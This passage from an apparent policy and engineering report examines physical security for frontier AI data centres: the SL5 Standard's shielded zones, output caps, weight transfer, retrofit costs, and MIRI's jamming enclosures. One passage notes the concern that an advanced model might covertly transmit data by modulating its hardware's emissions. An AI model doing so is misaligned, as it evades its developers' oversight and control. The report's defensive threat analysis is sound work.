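RAND also found that isolated networks do not always stay isolated. Many classified US networks run automatic checks for contact with the internet, and one expert put the number of unintended connections at about 300 a year, though it is unclear whether that is per network or in total. An attacker can also try to provoke a connection by disrupting an important service, hoping that staff will rush to restore it by plugging an outside device into the isolated system. SL5 requires the owner to forbid such connections even during an outage.

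In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security agencies. Even under RAND's SL5 design, models in production use would run outside the isolated network.

### The attacker in the SL5 Standard

The SL5 Standard turns the top level into requirements for buildings and equipment. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. They released version 0.1 in March 2026 and posted it on a preprint server in May. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as construction and chip design.

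The standard is an overlay on the NIST catalogue, so it fills in the details of NIST's general controls. For PE-19(1), for example, it specifies radio shielding, power conditioning and the TEMPEST document to follow.

The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts whose knowledge is years ahead of published research. They spend years on the operation, with a budget of up to $1 billion and access to infrastructure that a state has built over decades. Such an attacker could easily rent a building near the fence and record signals for months, so the old argument that eavesdropping is too slow and expensive is weak here.

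The main intended user is a company close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. An air gap would therefore be less of a drawback for it than for a business that depends on millions of outside users.

Version 0.1 also gives as one reason for shielded racks that an advanced model might communicate secretly by varying the electromagnetic emissions of its own hardware, which is how Zhan and colleagues' radio channel worked. Version 0.1 otherwise has no measures aimed specifically at models that act against their developers.

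### Red Zones

All equipment with network access to protected information must be in a Red Zone, a hardened area built to SCIF rules. A Black Zone has no network path to that information. This is stricter than the usual meaning of "black", which allows a cable to carry encrypted secrets.

The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous barrier that must also muffle sound. The standard forbids windows unless a safety code requires them, in which case they must not open and must block radio waves and light. People enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors. Only staff with the highest of the standard's five levels of vetting may enter without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times.

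Alarm response may take up to 15 minutes in a SCIF where classified material is locked in approved containers, and up to 5 minutes in one where it is left out. Running servers can't be locked in a safe, so an AI hall would presumably have to meet the 5-minute limit.

The standard bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones, and requires technicians to remove or disable the wireless parts of any equipment they install. Because ordinary components can still radiate, it also requires radio shielding around the Red Zone and calls for TEMPEST measures to be designed into the construction as far as practicable.

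The standard gives weak guidance on the amount of shielding. For the Red Zone, it cites NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92, whose title describes laboratory test requirements for compromising emanations. A laboratory test can show how much a machine emits, but the standard doesn't specify how many decibels of shielding the walls must provide, which a builder needs to know.

Power conditioning has a similar gap. According to the standard, it prevents a spy from analysing the power line, but ordinary filters would not hide slow changes in power draw.

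### Weight Enclaves and shielded racks

The SL5 Network is inside the Red Zones and has no connection to any outside network. It includes one or more Weight Enclaves, which contain the systems that read the weights directly, including those that train and run the models. An enclave runs only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers can try out unreviewed code elsewhere on the SL5 Network, in confined environments without direct access to the weights.

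Systems that process protected models in an enclave also need shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106, the agency's specification for shielded rooms, or an equivalent. Thiergart and colleagues summarise that requirement as 100 dB of attenuation from 1 kHz to 10 GHz. The specification does require that much from power filters, but it requires much less from the enclosure at the lowest frequencies, with only 20 dB against magnetic fields at 1 kHz.

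The difference affects how much steel a manufacturer needs. At about 20 dB per millimetre, 100 dB of magnetic shielding at 1 kHz would take roughly 5 millimetres of steel. For a rack 60 centimetres wide, 1.2 metres deep and 2.2 metres high, a shell that thick would weigh about 370 kilograms, five times as much as a 1-millimetre shell. A buyer should copy NSA's table into the contract rather than the one-line summary.

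The standard also requires accelerators to encrypt everything they send to each other. The thousands of copper cables between the chips in a rack would then carry encrypted data and become black, while the chips would stay red. Encryption does not hide when the links are busy, so a listener could still observe patterns of activity.

Current chips don't meet all of these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators rely on the main processor for part of their protection, and that commercial security designs don't cover physical attacks. Chip designers need years to add such features, so an AI company has to ask for them well before it buys the chips.

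### A request and its answer

Suppose a researcher in a San Francisco office asks a protected model to plan an experiment. The office is itself a Red Zone, so she leaves her phone outside and types the request at a wired computer, with a second cleared person in the room.

The request leaves the office through two encryption devices in series, made by different companies so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. Matching devices at the data centre decrypt the request, which then enters the Weight Enclave through a controlled interface. There the accelerators run the model and produce, say, 10,000 tokens of private reasoning and a 500-token answer.

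The answer then has to pass through a hardware cap on outgoing data. The cap calculated earlier for keeping a 1-terabyte model secret for two years is about 127,000 bits per second. At that rate, the answer takes an eighth of a second to send, but with the reasoning included it would take more than two and a half seconds. Thiergart and colleagues suggest deleting the reasoning before the answer leaves, which in this example allows 21 times as many requests under the same cap.

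The cap works only if the shielding does, because a radio channel as fast as the fastest one Zhan and colleagues measured would carry more than twice as much data as the cap allows.

The cap also conflicts with the standard's main purpose. In automated research, a protected model writes experiments that run outside the enclave, so all of that code has to cross the boundary. If 10,000 copies of the model each send out 50 tokens a second, together they need 16 million bits per second, and at that rate a thief could remove the terabyte of weights in under six days. Thiergart and colleagues propose sending out only high-level plans, which less capable models outside the enclave would turn into code. Where the necessary output is still too large for a useful cap, they require different controls.

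Ordinary SCIF rules require a protected distribution system only for unencrypted data, but the SL5 Standard requires one for all Weight Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, encrypted or not. The standard does not explain the change. One benefit is that a spy who can't tap the line can't record encrypted traffic and decrypt it later with a stolen key.

Hardened or alarmed conduit is practical between neighbouring buildings. An overview in the standard mentions it only for nearby connections, but the detailed rule has no distance limit. Read literally, that rule would require such conduit along the whole route of an answer sent to San Francisco. The next version should state which rule applies to distant offices.

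### Moving a set of weights

Each Weight Enclave must fit within one physical facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Transferring the same 1-terabyte model to a second site would take two years at the cap in the example, so the standard requires the company to use encrypted physical media.

The standard requires two authorised people to approve the operation, including at least one custodian with the highest level of vetting. Staff then copy the encrypted weights to a drive and take it to the other enclave. The standard calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" on the way but lets the owner choose them. Sending the key separately would be a sensible precaution, so that a thief who intercepts the drive can't read it.

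A thief could try to use this official route to get past the guards. The receiving site therefore needs to check that the drive contains the expected weights and no malware, and the sending site needs to account for every copy.

### Training across several sites

The same rule has a much larger effect on training. When two sites train one model together, each calculates corrections to the weights, called gradients, and the sites normally combine these after every step. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) describe how Microsoft connects data centres in different places with dedicated optical fibre to train a model together in near real time. Companies do this because a single site may not have enough power or cooling.

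A model with 500 billion weights of 16 bits each fills 1 terabyte, and so does an uncompressed set of its gradients. If a training step takes 10 seconds, each site has to send 800 billion bits per second, more than six million times the cap in the example.

A courier who carries one terabyte a day averages about 93 million bits per second. That is far above the cap, but the sites could exchange data only once a day instead of 8,640 times. Over a 90-day training run, they would combine their work 90 times instead of nearly 780,000 times. Compressing the gradients would reduce the data but wouldn't make the courier arrive more often.

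Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across several sites may be infeasible under this rule. They offer one speculative alternative, in which sites use reinforcement learning (training a model on scored attempts at a task) and exchange gradients once a day on physical media. They also ask whether a network link with several encryption devices could be safe enough to relax the rule. For now, the simplest way to comply is to train on one large campus, if the owner can get enough electricity for it.

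### What version 0.1 leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues list the questions they have not settled, and several of these determine what a builder would actually construct.

The TEMPEST zone class for Red Zones has not been chosen, so a company with a large rural site can't tell whether its land reduces the shielding it needs.

They also haven't decided whether racks need NSA's full attenuation or a lower figure. A lower figure seems reasonable if the room is shielded as well. If the room and the racks each provide 60 dB, together they would weaken the signal to an outside listener by up to 120 dB. Only the rack's 60 dB would weaken the signal to a receiver hidden in the hall, but by the estimate based on *Kraken*, that receiver would still have to record for decades.

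A Weight Enclave can be separated from other systems by rack, room or building. With 1,152 GPUs in each 40-rack pod, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs fills about 3,500 racks. If every rack has one knife-edge door that needs attention once a month, staff would service more than 100 doors a day. A shielded room or building has far fewer doors, but one bad seam exposes everything inside. For large clusters, a well-shielded building with lighter shielding on the racks looks more practical than thousands of racks built to the full specification.

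Separate Red Zones may also share power, cooling and fire-suppression systems. The standard does not yet specify how to isolate the zones from each other, although pipes and power cables can carry signals between rooms. It also leaves each owner to set the cap on outgoing data.

Companies even have some choice over which SCIF rules to apply. A company concerned only with the theft of weights and keys may apply a different subset from one that also fears sabotage or the theft of research ideas, so two companies could both claim to follow the standard and have quite different buildings.

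The most serious gap may be certification. A government official normally accredits a SCIF, but under version 0.1 the company's own chief security officer or site manager does so. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives meaningful assurance. GAO's 1986 audit showed that government inspection is no guarantee either, but a security officer who reports to the company's management has an obvious reason to accept a room that is late and over budget. Independent measurements of the finished shield would be much better evidence than either kind of sign-off.

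Version 0.1 still appears to be the latest public version. The agenda of a workshop that NIST (2026) held in July includes a talk on "AI705" by Luis Cosio of the SL5 Task Force. AI705 is an overlay on the SCIF rules that covers emanation protection for AI data centres. It might answer some of these questions, but its text does not appear to be public.

### Related proposals and their legal force

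In August 2026, RAND concluded that owners could use proven technology to build the data centres it proposed for finished models. This is compatible with its pessimism in 2024, because the design is too restrictive for general use. The design relies partly on formal methods, which prove mathematically that a component behaves as specified.

RAND's summary of the design mentions no measures against emanations. A circuit proven never to send a secret to its output could still radiate that secret, so such a facility would need separate physical protection.

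The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a policy study published in February 2026, compared the security standards that data centres commonly use with the needs of AI training. It found that these standards rarely recommend sufficient control of emanations outside classified settings. The foundation proposes adapting existing standards through overlays, as Thiergart and colleagues did a month later. Its main near-term recommendations concern networks, stored copies of models and incident response plans, so they would do little about radio leakage.

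The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, puts more emphasis on the chips. Its report *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, based partly on input from 21 experts, lists side-channel attacks as one of three neglected threats. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended and hard for outsiders to study, because manufacturers keep their designs secret. It wants governments to fund research on hardening the chips, much as the Naval Research Laboratory weakened cipher machines' signals at the source in the 1950s. Chips that emit weaker signals would help owners who can't shield a whole building, but they will come too late for the data halls now under construction.

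IAPS also calls for a security standard that starts with current good practice and later adds protection against the most capable states. NIST has begun work on such a standard, but the first draft, by Guo and Tomlinson, covers only the computing environment and leaves the site, the physical infrastructure and the power and cooling systems to a separate project. They discuss side channels between customers who share hardware, and suggest limiting connection speeds at some high-security sites, but they set no controls on emanations. Their four "zones" are functional parts of a computer system, such as storage and management, and are unrelated to TEMPEST zones.

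None of these documents binds a private AI company. RAND, the foundation and IAPS can only make recommendations, and the SL5 Task Force has no power to enforce its standard. NIST's publication is a draft, open for comment from July 27 to September 25, 2026, and private organisations may choose whether to use it.

A contract or a law could make such rules binding. IAPS suggests that governments use a future standard to set conditions for procurement and exports. Thiergart and colleagues cite an existing clause in US defence procurement rules on protection against compromising emanations. An AI company whose contract included that clause would have to comply with it even if it rejected the SL5 Standard.

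IAPS argues for binding rules because companies are likely to spend too little on protection. A company that loses its weights suffers only part of the harm, and the rest falls on other companies and national security. The argument is especially strong for emanations, because a company may never find out that someone has intercepted them.

### Use by AI developers

Security staff from leading AI companies helped shape these documents. Thiergart and colleagues thank Jason Clinton, a deputy chief information security officer at Anthropic, and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, among others, but note that the people named do not necessarily endorse the whole document. Their contributions show that the companies' security teams know about the proposals, but they are not evidence that either company has shielded a building or ordered a shielded rack.

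The task force wants companies to be prepared to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, and it aims to make this possible by 2028 or 2029. It does not ask them to adopt SL5 immediately, so a company could follow the plan for years by reserving land and ordering suitable buildings while still operating at a lower level.

The Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that hosts the SL5 Taskforce, says on its web page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practices at frontier AI companies fall short of SL5. It expects that, without a change of course, companies will automate AI research before they reach that level. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national programme that would include work on facility security. These assessments come from people campaigning for stronger protection, but both groups have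 worked closely with the companies' security staff and are in a good position to know what the companies do.

The one claim of a change in practice comes from Paul Calatayud, the chief executive of Voltscape. Data Centre Magazine quotes him as saying that frontier AI companies now require their hosting partners to protect the "wireless airspace", which the article describes as continuous monitoring for Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, mobile and other wireless devices. Calatayud has a commercial interest in the subject, and the article names no company in its account of his claim. Such monitoring could reveal a hidden transmitter, but it would not weaken the servers' emissions or detect a receiver that does not transmit.

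Companies also have good reason to keep their defences secret, as RAND acknowledged in 2024, so silence about shielding is weak evidence that a company has none. A company could disclose the measured attenuation of a finished room, and who tested it, without revealing the room's weak points.

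## 2025 and 2026: build protection in, or add it later?

Shielding built into a new building typically weakens signals by 100 dB or more, while shielding added later typically weakens them by about 60 dB. Both figures come from *MIL-HDBK-232A*, the Defense Department's 1987 red/black handbook. The handbook doesn't explain the difference, but the likely reason is that welders and testers can reach every seam in an empty building before anything covers it, whereas in a finished one they have to work around columns, pipes and ducts.

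The missing 40 dB matters most if someone has hidden a transmitter inside. Suppose the transmitter emits 1 milliwatt across a band 1 GHz wide, and a listener with a simple antenna sits 10 metres away, just outside the shield. At about 1 GHz, the signal loses roughly 52 dB over that distance. With a 60 dB shield, the Shannon-Hartley limit is then about 2 million bits per second, enough to send a terabyte of weights in 45 days. With a 100 dB shield, the limit is about 200 bits per second, and the terabyte would take more than 1,200 years. A 256-bit key would get through either shield in about a second or less. A real transmitter would be slower, because the calculation assumes ideal coding and no noise except thermal noise.

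A spy who only listens to the chips' own emissions is much worse off. According to the estimate based on *Kraken*, this spy would have to record for decades to test a single weight through a 60 dB shield, so a retrofit of ordinary quality would be a strong defence against the published attacks. Extra land around the site can also compensate for weaker shielding, because the radio signal is 40 dB weaker at 1 kilometre than at 10 metres.

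### Site, lease and budget

Land is the hardest thing to add later, because a neighbour may refuse to sell. The Security Industry Association (2026), a trade body for security suppliers, recommends involving security staff before a data-centre company buys land or signs a lease. It says they should consider present and future neighbours, and avoid sites that would need very expensive measures to make up for a poor location. The association's members sell such measures, so it has no obvious commercial reason to give this advice.

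A tenant has less freedom than an owner. Mondaq's *Leasing SCIF Space*, legal advice for government contractors, recommends negotiating the landlord's approval of future upgrades in advance and checking that the lease will last long enough to justify them. It also warns that tenants can't renovate a SCIF while they occupy it, so they need temporary space or have to upgrade one area at a time.

Early budgets can also rule out protection. According to a Security Industry Association (2025) report, an old rule of thumb gives physical security 1 to 1.5% of the cost of building a data centre. Many projects now need more, and budgets based on the old figure often force late cuts to security. Shielding is especially likely to be cut, because a hall works just as well without it.

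Some existing buildings will have to be converted wherever the data centre is. In a talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) said that leading engineers do not want to move to the desert to work beside the machines. Most companies will presumably have to build the Red Zones for their city offices inside existing buildings, where strangers may work on the other side of a wall.

### Floors, ceilings and weight

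The US Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023) tells designers to treat a secure room as a six-sided box. The protection has to continue above false ceilings and below raised floors, and any radio shield needs an unbroken electrical connection where walls, floor, ceiling and doors meet. Many existing SCIFs would fail this test because, as *In Compliance* explains, the foil in their walls usually extends only 6 to 8 inches onto the floor and ceiling.

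Completing the shield around a working AI hall means laying metal under the racks. Each Vera Rubin rack weighs about 4,000 pounds and has power, coolant and fibre connections, so workers would have to shut it down, drain it and move it. The ceiling is easier to reach but is usually full of pipes, cable trays and lights. The US Department of Defense forbids mounting anything on a shield in a way that weakens it, and suggests building a second wall inside the shield to carry services. Designers can allow space for this wall in a new hall, but in an existing hall it may block an aisle.

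The weight of shielding a hall is a bigger problem for the roof than for the floor. Steel sheet 2 millimetres thick weighs about 16 kilograms per square metre, while a rack with a footprint of 0.72 square metres already loads the floor with about 2,500 kilograms per square metre. But the same sheet covering a 50,000-square-foot hall (4,645 square metres) weighs about 73 tonnes, and the roof of an existing building may not have been designed to hold it. Shielding individual racks concentrates the extra weight on the floor beneath them, which may already be near its limit. The 5-millimetre steel shell estimated for the SL5 requirement would add about 370 kilograms per rack, or a fifth of the rack's weight.

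Grounding is even harder to correct afterwards. The NSA allows only one electrical connection between a shield and the building, and a working hall has thousands of bolts, pipe supports and cable trays that could create another. In a new building, the contractor can put an insulating layer under the shield and measure the resistance as each trade finishes. In a retrofit, someone has to find every accidental connection, including those behind finished surfaces.

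### Power, cooling and cables

According to the US Department of Defense, an uninterruptible power supply inside the protected area may make power filters unnecessary. The designer of a new facility can place the batteries and converters inside the shield from the start, but an existing data centre may have them in another room or building, with long cables leading to the racks.

Filters can be added later, but each has to sit in the shield itself, with its input on one side of the metal and its output on the other. Otherwise, according to the trade magazine Power Systems Design, a signal can radiate around the filter and get back onto the clean side of the cable. A hall with 100 racks drawing 200 kilowatts each would need six three-phase sets of MPE's largest filters. These need wall space and access for maintenance, and installing them means interrupting the power supply.

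Coolant pipes present a similar problem, because workers would have to drain part of a running cooling system to fit the welded sleeves and insulating sections. In a new building, the contractor can weld in spare sleeves and cap them until someone needs them.

Cable routes are easier to change, particularly if the trays have spare room. But NPSA, the UK's protective security authority, warns that adding networks for cameras or door controls increases the chance that a signal will pass from a secure cable to an insecure one. A retrofit plan therefore has to cover the wiring of any security systems it adds.

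Downtime may cost more than the materials. If a group of eight racks costs $32 million and stays in use for five years, each idle day wastes about $17,500 of its value, not counting lost revenue. A nine-day shutdown would waste more than $150,000. The cheapest time to retrofit is therefore when the owner is replacing the racks anyway.

### What secure construction costs

Published prices are mostly for SCIFs, which are usually offices, and come largely from firms that build or advise on them. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives a range of $350 to $1,000 per square foot. *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026), from the consultancy Plante Moran, gives around $500 per square foot for large SCIFs and often more than $1,000 for small or complex ones. Labour adds to the price because everyone who works on the site must be a US citizen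 and some need security clearances.

These are total prices, so the extra cost of security is lower. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) gives one way to estimate this extra cost. Planners start with the price of an ordinary office building of the same size in the same place, then add one amount per square foot for stronger construction and another for security administration.

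At $500 per square foot, a 50,000-square-foot hall would cost $25 million. If it held 400 racks at $4 million each, the racks would cost $1.6 billion, and the hall would cost about 1.6% as much. That estimate leaves out the heavy power and cooling systems of an AI hall and the welded shield needed to meet NSA 94-106. Even at three times the price, the hall would cost less than 5% as much as the racks.

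Delay could be more expensive. Over a five-year life, $1.6 billion of racks lose about $27 million of their value each month, so opening a month late would waste more than the entire $25 million. This gives a company a strong reason to leave out anything that might hold up construction, but also a reason to decide on the shielding early, while other work still determines the schedule.

Strategic Solutions Unlimited, a SCIF builder, says that fitting out space in an existing building is typically the cheapest option. IAPS argues that building security into an AI data centre from the outset is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes the only way. The two claims are compatible because they concern different kinds of building. The builder's price covers work on existing space, often an office that workers can empty first, and excludes the cost of the building itself, whereas IAPS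 is discussing data centres full of expensive equipment.

The US government has reached a similar view about radio shielding in its own secure rooms (SCIFs). According to Adamo Security's *As RF requirements for SCIFs become standard*, the Defense Intelligence Agency issued a memo requiring shielding in all future SCIFs and quickly withdrew it, but still recommended considering shielding in new SCIFs as a "future cost-saving measure". In July 2023 the Navy announced that new, renovated and converted SCIFs supporting its programmes must have an approved shielding product on every perimeter surface. Adamo builds SCIFs and benefits from such rules, but the Navy's inclusion of renovations shows that it considers retrofitting feasible, at least in offices.

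Building in too much protection is also a risk. The US Department of Defense doesn't let its own projects use shielded rooms, filters or suppressed equipment without specific approval. Sites on military bases in the United States normally need only red/black separation. Sites off a base, or with a wall, floor or ceiling shared with a non-government tenant, may need more. Most AI data centres are off base and so may need the extra protection, but the approval rule is still a reason to review each site before ordering shielding.

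### How long it takes

Even the smallest SCIF rarely goes from bidding to occupancy in less than six months, according to Adamo Security. Bryan Construction's *How to Build a SCIF* says that soundproof doors and power filters alone can take up to a year to arrive.

Commercial developers often save months by starting construction before the design is finished, but government rules can prohibit this. When an entire Navy facility is a SCIF, NAVFAC (2022) requires the design to be finished before contractors bid, so that the security plan is part of the contract. A company that starts building a shielded hall before the design is finished risks discovering a missing pipe sleeve after the wall is up.

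A changed standard can take years to be applied in existing buildings. In 2025, Area Development reported that a revision of ICD 705 was expected to put more emphasis on TEMPEST and radio protection, and that agencies would generally give contractors four to five years to comply. Builders of new halls now have better guidance. WBDG (2026), an online library of US government building criteria, lists a 70-page military specification for radio shielding of fixed facilities, published in May 2026. A private company could copy the specification's wording into a construction contract.

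These lead times support the SL5 Task Force's main argument. Thiergart and colleagues write that the capabilities in their standard "cannot be retrofitted on short notice when the need becomes urgent". A company that orders its filters the day it decides to reach SL5 might not receive them within the task force's six-month target. In her talk, Thiergart called SL5 a massive infrastructure project that had to happen within one to two years, and estimated that the industry was already about three years late.

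The argument is about time and applies to staff vetting and chip design as well as buildings. The standard gives no prices or construction schedules and doesn't compare a new hall with a converted one. Its "as far as practicable" rule on TEMPEST construction also allows exceptions. The standard therefore gives good reasons to start early, but doesn't show that every physical defence must be in place before the first rack arrives.

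### A retrofit for eight racks

MIRI's May 2026 post makes the most detailed case for adding protection later. It proposes a metal enclosure around each unit of eight NVIDIA Blackwell racks. The parts would cost about $35,000 to $150,000 per unit, or roughly 0.1 to 0.5% of the price of the equipment inside, at $4 million a rack.

The enclosure is made of ordinary sheet metal and covers at least five sides. Cables, water and air enter through metal ducts that combine at least two right-angle bends with honeycomb mesh. The mesh probably matters more than the bends for radio signals, because a wide metal duct can carry a high-frequency wave around a corner. Additional metal sheets between the racks block strong signals at short range.

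A jammer inside the enclosure then fills the relevant frequencies with random noise, and a sensor checks for hidden transmitters. The noise would normally block the sensor's reception too, so MIRI suggests either pausing the jammer at moments the cheater can't predict or giving the sensor a copy of the noise to subtract. Researchers have used subtraction in ordinary radios to suppress a jammer's noise by 39 dB.

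Other parts of the design deal with signals that don't travel through the air. Filters and jamming protect the power cables. Air gaps between the racks, and soft mounts beneath them, stop vibrations. The coolant falls through open air into a transparent tank. This interrupts sound travelling through the water and would expose a hidden cable. A sheet of tempered glass under each rack shatters if someone drills up from a tunnel. Where data leaves on fibre, the inspectors' own converters turn the light into an electrical signal and back, so no light from the owner's equipment gets out.

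Inspectors also open some of the equipment. If a fraction p of the machines contain hidden hardware, and inspectors always recognise it, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n machines is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Checking ten racks gives a 65% chance of catching a cheater who has modified one rack in ten, but less than a 10% chance if the cheater has modified one in a hundred. Destroying ten racks by taking them apart would cost $40 million, whereas the parts for enclosing all 400 racks in the hypothetical hall would cost between $1.75 million and $7.5 million.

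The low price therefore leaves out much of the real cost, including guards, inspections and downtime, and it assumes worldwide mass production. The metal sheets for one enclosure cover 68 square metres, weigh 534 kilograms and cost less than $450 before fabrication. Filters probably cost the most, and manufacturers now make them largely by hand and to order. MIRI describes the estimate as work in progress. The whole design is based on a three-week study, and nobody has built a prototype.

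### The 62 dB bound

MIRI tolerates a few thousand bits per second, which is too slow to be useful for secretly training a large model. Limiting a 1 GHz band to 1,000 bits per second requires noise about 1.4 million times (62 dB) as powerful as the signal.

The jamming power needed depends on the strongest signal the sensors could miss. To drown out a 1-milliwatt transmitter, the jammer would have to produce about 1.5 kilowatts of noise, which is hardly practical beside sensitive electronics. But if the sensors reliably detected anything above a nanowatt (a billionth of a watt), a cheater would have to stay below that level, and a jammer of about 1.5 milliwatts would be enough.

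MIRI's formula combines the effects of shielding and jamming. This makes sense for a receiver in a neighbouring enclosure, because two layers of metal weaken the signal while a jammer close to the receiver keeps the noise strong. It works less well for a listener outside the building. The enclosure weakens the jammer's noise as much as it weakens the signal, so the ratio between them stays the same. For that listener,

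SNR = (S × a) / (J × a + N)

S is the power of the hidden signal, J is the power of the jamming, N is the background noise at the listener's position, and a is the fraction of the power that gets through the enclosure and across the distance. When the leaked jamming is much stronger than the background noise, a cancels out and better shielding makes no difference. Shielding helps again once the leaked jamming falls below the background noise. An owner worried about outside listeners therefore can't simply add the shield's decibels to the jammer's.

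Jamming is also less effective against side channels. A patient spy can average out the noise, and one with several antennas may be able to separate the jammer's signal from the chips' emissions by direction. MIRI doesn't address the legal questions about jamming, but it expects the enclosure to help by keeping the noise inside.

### Do the two cases conflict?

The two proposals differ mainly in the opponent they address. MIRI's is designed for a data-centre owner who cheats, whom even a moderate chance of discovery may deter. A foreign spy listening from a rented flat has much less to lose, because if the police find the flat, the spy's government can deny involvement and try again elsewhere.

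They also differ in what they want to send out. A limit of 1,000 bits per second makes it hopeless to train a large model in secret, but would not protect the keys and research ideas that Thiergart and colleagues also want to keep safe.

MIRI also does not claim to match their shielding. Because AI racks are so hard to enclose to NSA's specification, it uses cheaper enclosures and relies on jamming and sensors for the remaining protection. If the SL5 Task Force keeps the NSA requirement for racks in its next version, MIRI's enclosures would not comply.

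Unlike MIRI's inspectors, an honest owner can choose the suppliers, search the racks before switching them on and watch the staff who maintain them. These precautions reduce the risk of hidden transmitters, so the owner doesn't need much of the jamming equipment. The enclosures and filters would still weaken the chips' own emissions. An owner who didn't build protection in from the start can therefore reuse parts of MIRI's design, although its cost and performance figures don't apply directly.

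MIRI and the SL5 Task Force disagree less than they seem to. If MIRI is roughly right about cost, an owner can add moderate shielding to a finished hall for far less than the price of the racks. The SL5 Task Force's warning is then too broad if it covers every physical defence, but it remains convincing for a full NSA-grade shield, land, and anything that takes more than six months to deliver.

### The case for monitoring instead

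Some people in the industry would rather monitor radio signals than block them. In Bastille's *AI Data Centers & The New Security Landscape*, a recorded panel discussion, the company's chief technology officer, Brett Walkenhorst, said that wrapping a whole data centre in metal was possible in theory. But he argued that it would cost orders of magnitude more than monitoring, that one bad seam would let signals out, and that the seams would get worse with age. Bastille sells radio monitoring and announced a deal to install it in Oracle's AI data centres worldwide. The other main speaker, Paul Calatayud, advises Bastille.

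Bastille's sensors normally cover 100 MHz to 6 GHz, and up to 7.125 GHz for the newest Wi-Fi. They identify devices by their signals and locate them inside the building. In one data centre, the system detected a phone that regularly appeared in the hall and connected to something in a server rack for about an hour at a time. Walkenhorst did not say whether any data was stolen. At 10 million bits per second, such a connection could carry 4.5 gigabytes per visit, so a terabyte would take about 222 visits, or 23 at 100 million bits per second.

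A shield around the building would not have stopped the phone from connecting to the rack, which supports Bastille's point that shielding does nothing about devices already inside. But the shield would have cut the phone off from the mobile network. The visitor would then have had to store the data on the phone and carry it out past the guards.

Walkenhorst is right that shielding deteriorates, as the Army's bolted rooms did, but that is a reason to weld the seams and retest them. Deterioration does not make large shields impractical, since the Navy was already using them in the 1980s. The panel gave no prices. Monitoring may well be a hundred times cheaper, but for a hall with $1.6 billion of equipment, the cost of a shield has to be weighed against the value of what it protects.

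Monitoring also can't replace a shield against a passive listener, and Bastille's normal range misses signals below 100 MHz and anything on a power cable. The two defences work better together because a shield keeps out broadcasts and neighbours' phones, which makes a hidden transmitter inside easier to detect.

### Rack, room or building

*MIL-HDBK-232A* compares shields of several sizes, from a box around a single machine to an enclosure around an entire facility. It warns that shielding a whole facility may be very expensive and unnecessary, and that a shielded cabinet stops protecting when someone opens the door. The table compares three sizes for 400 racks, assuming a square hall of 50,000 square feet that is 6 metres high.

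| Shield around | Metal surface in total | Enclosures to maintain | Blocks a receiver hidden in the hall | Best time to add it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each rack | 3,700 m² | 400 | Yes | When the owner replaces the racks |
| A small room for eight racks | 3,400 m² | 50 | Yes, if it is outside the room | During a short shutdown, if the aisles are wide enough |
| The whole hall | 10,900 m² | 1 | No | Before the racks arrive |

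The hall needs about three times as much metal because it also encloses the aisles and the space above the racks. But it has far fewer doors, filters and pipe entries to maintain. The US Department of Defense likewise advises combining several secure rooms into one where possible, to save on construction and upkeep. Staff can also work anywhere in the hall without opening the shield.

In a new building, the main shield is therefore best built around the whole hall, with light shielding on the racks if the owner also fears hidden receivers. In a hall already in use, small shielded rooms are more realistic because workers can add them one at a time, and a poor seam exposes only eight racks. Shielding individual racks makes most sense when only a few hold sensitive equipment, such as the machines that store encryption keys.

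Some other measures are also easy to add at any time, while a few are practically impossible.

| Measure | Can the owner add it later? |
|---|---|
| Radio monitoring and searches | Yes, without stopping work |
| Fibre in place of copper between racks | Yes, during an equipment change |
| Separate red and black cable trays | Yes, if there is room |
| Power filters | Yes, but with a shutdown and up to a year's wait |
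| Shielded walls and ceiling | Yes, with difficulty, if the structure can carry them |
| Shielded floor | Only after removing the racks |
| Full electrical isolation of the shield | Rarely in an occupied building |
| Encrypted links between chips | Only by buying chips that support them |
| More land | Only if the neighbours sell |

An owner who isn't sure that shielding will be necessary can prepare for it cheaply, starting with the floor. At the steel prices MIRI quotes, the 73 tonnes of sheet for a 50,000-square-foot floor would cost about $43,000 to $61,000. Welding and insulation would cost considerably more than the steel, but still little compared with emptying a full hall to shield the floor later. The designer can also leave wall space for filters, fit capped sleeves for pipes and make the roof strong enough to hold a steel ceiling. The owner could then finish the shield later without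 moving the racks.
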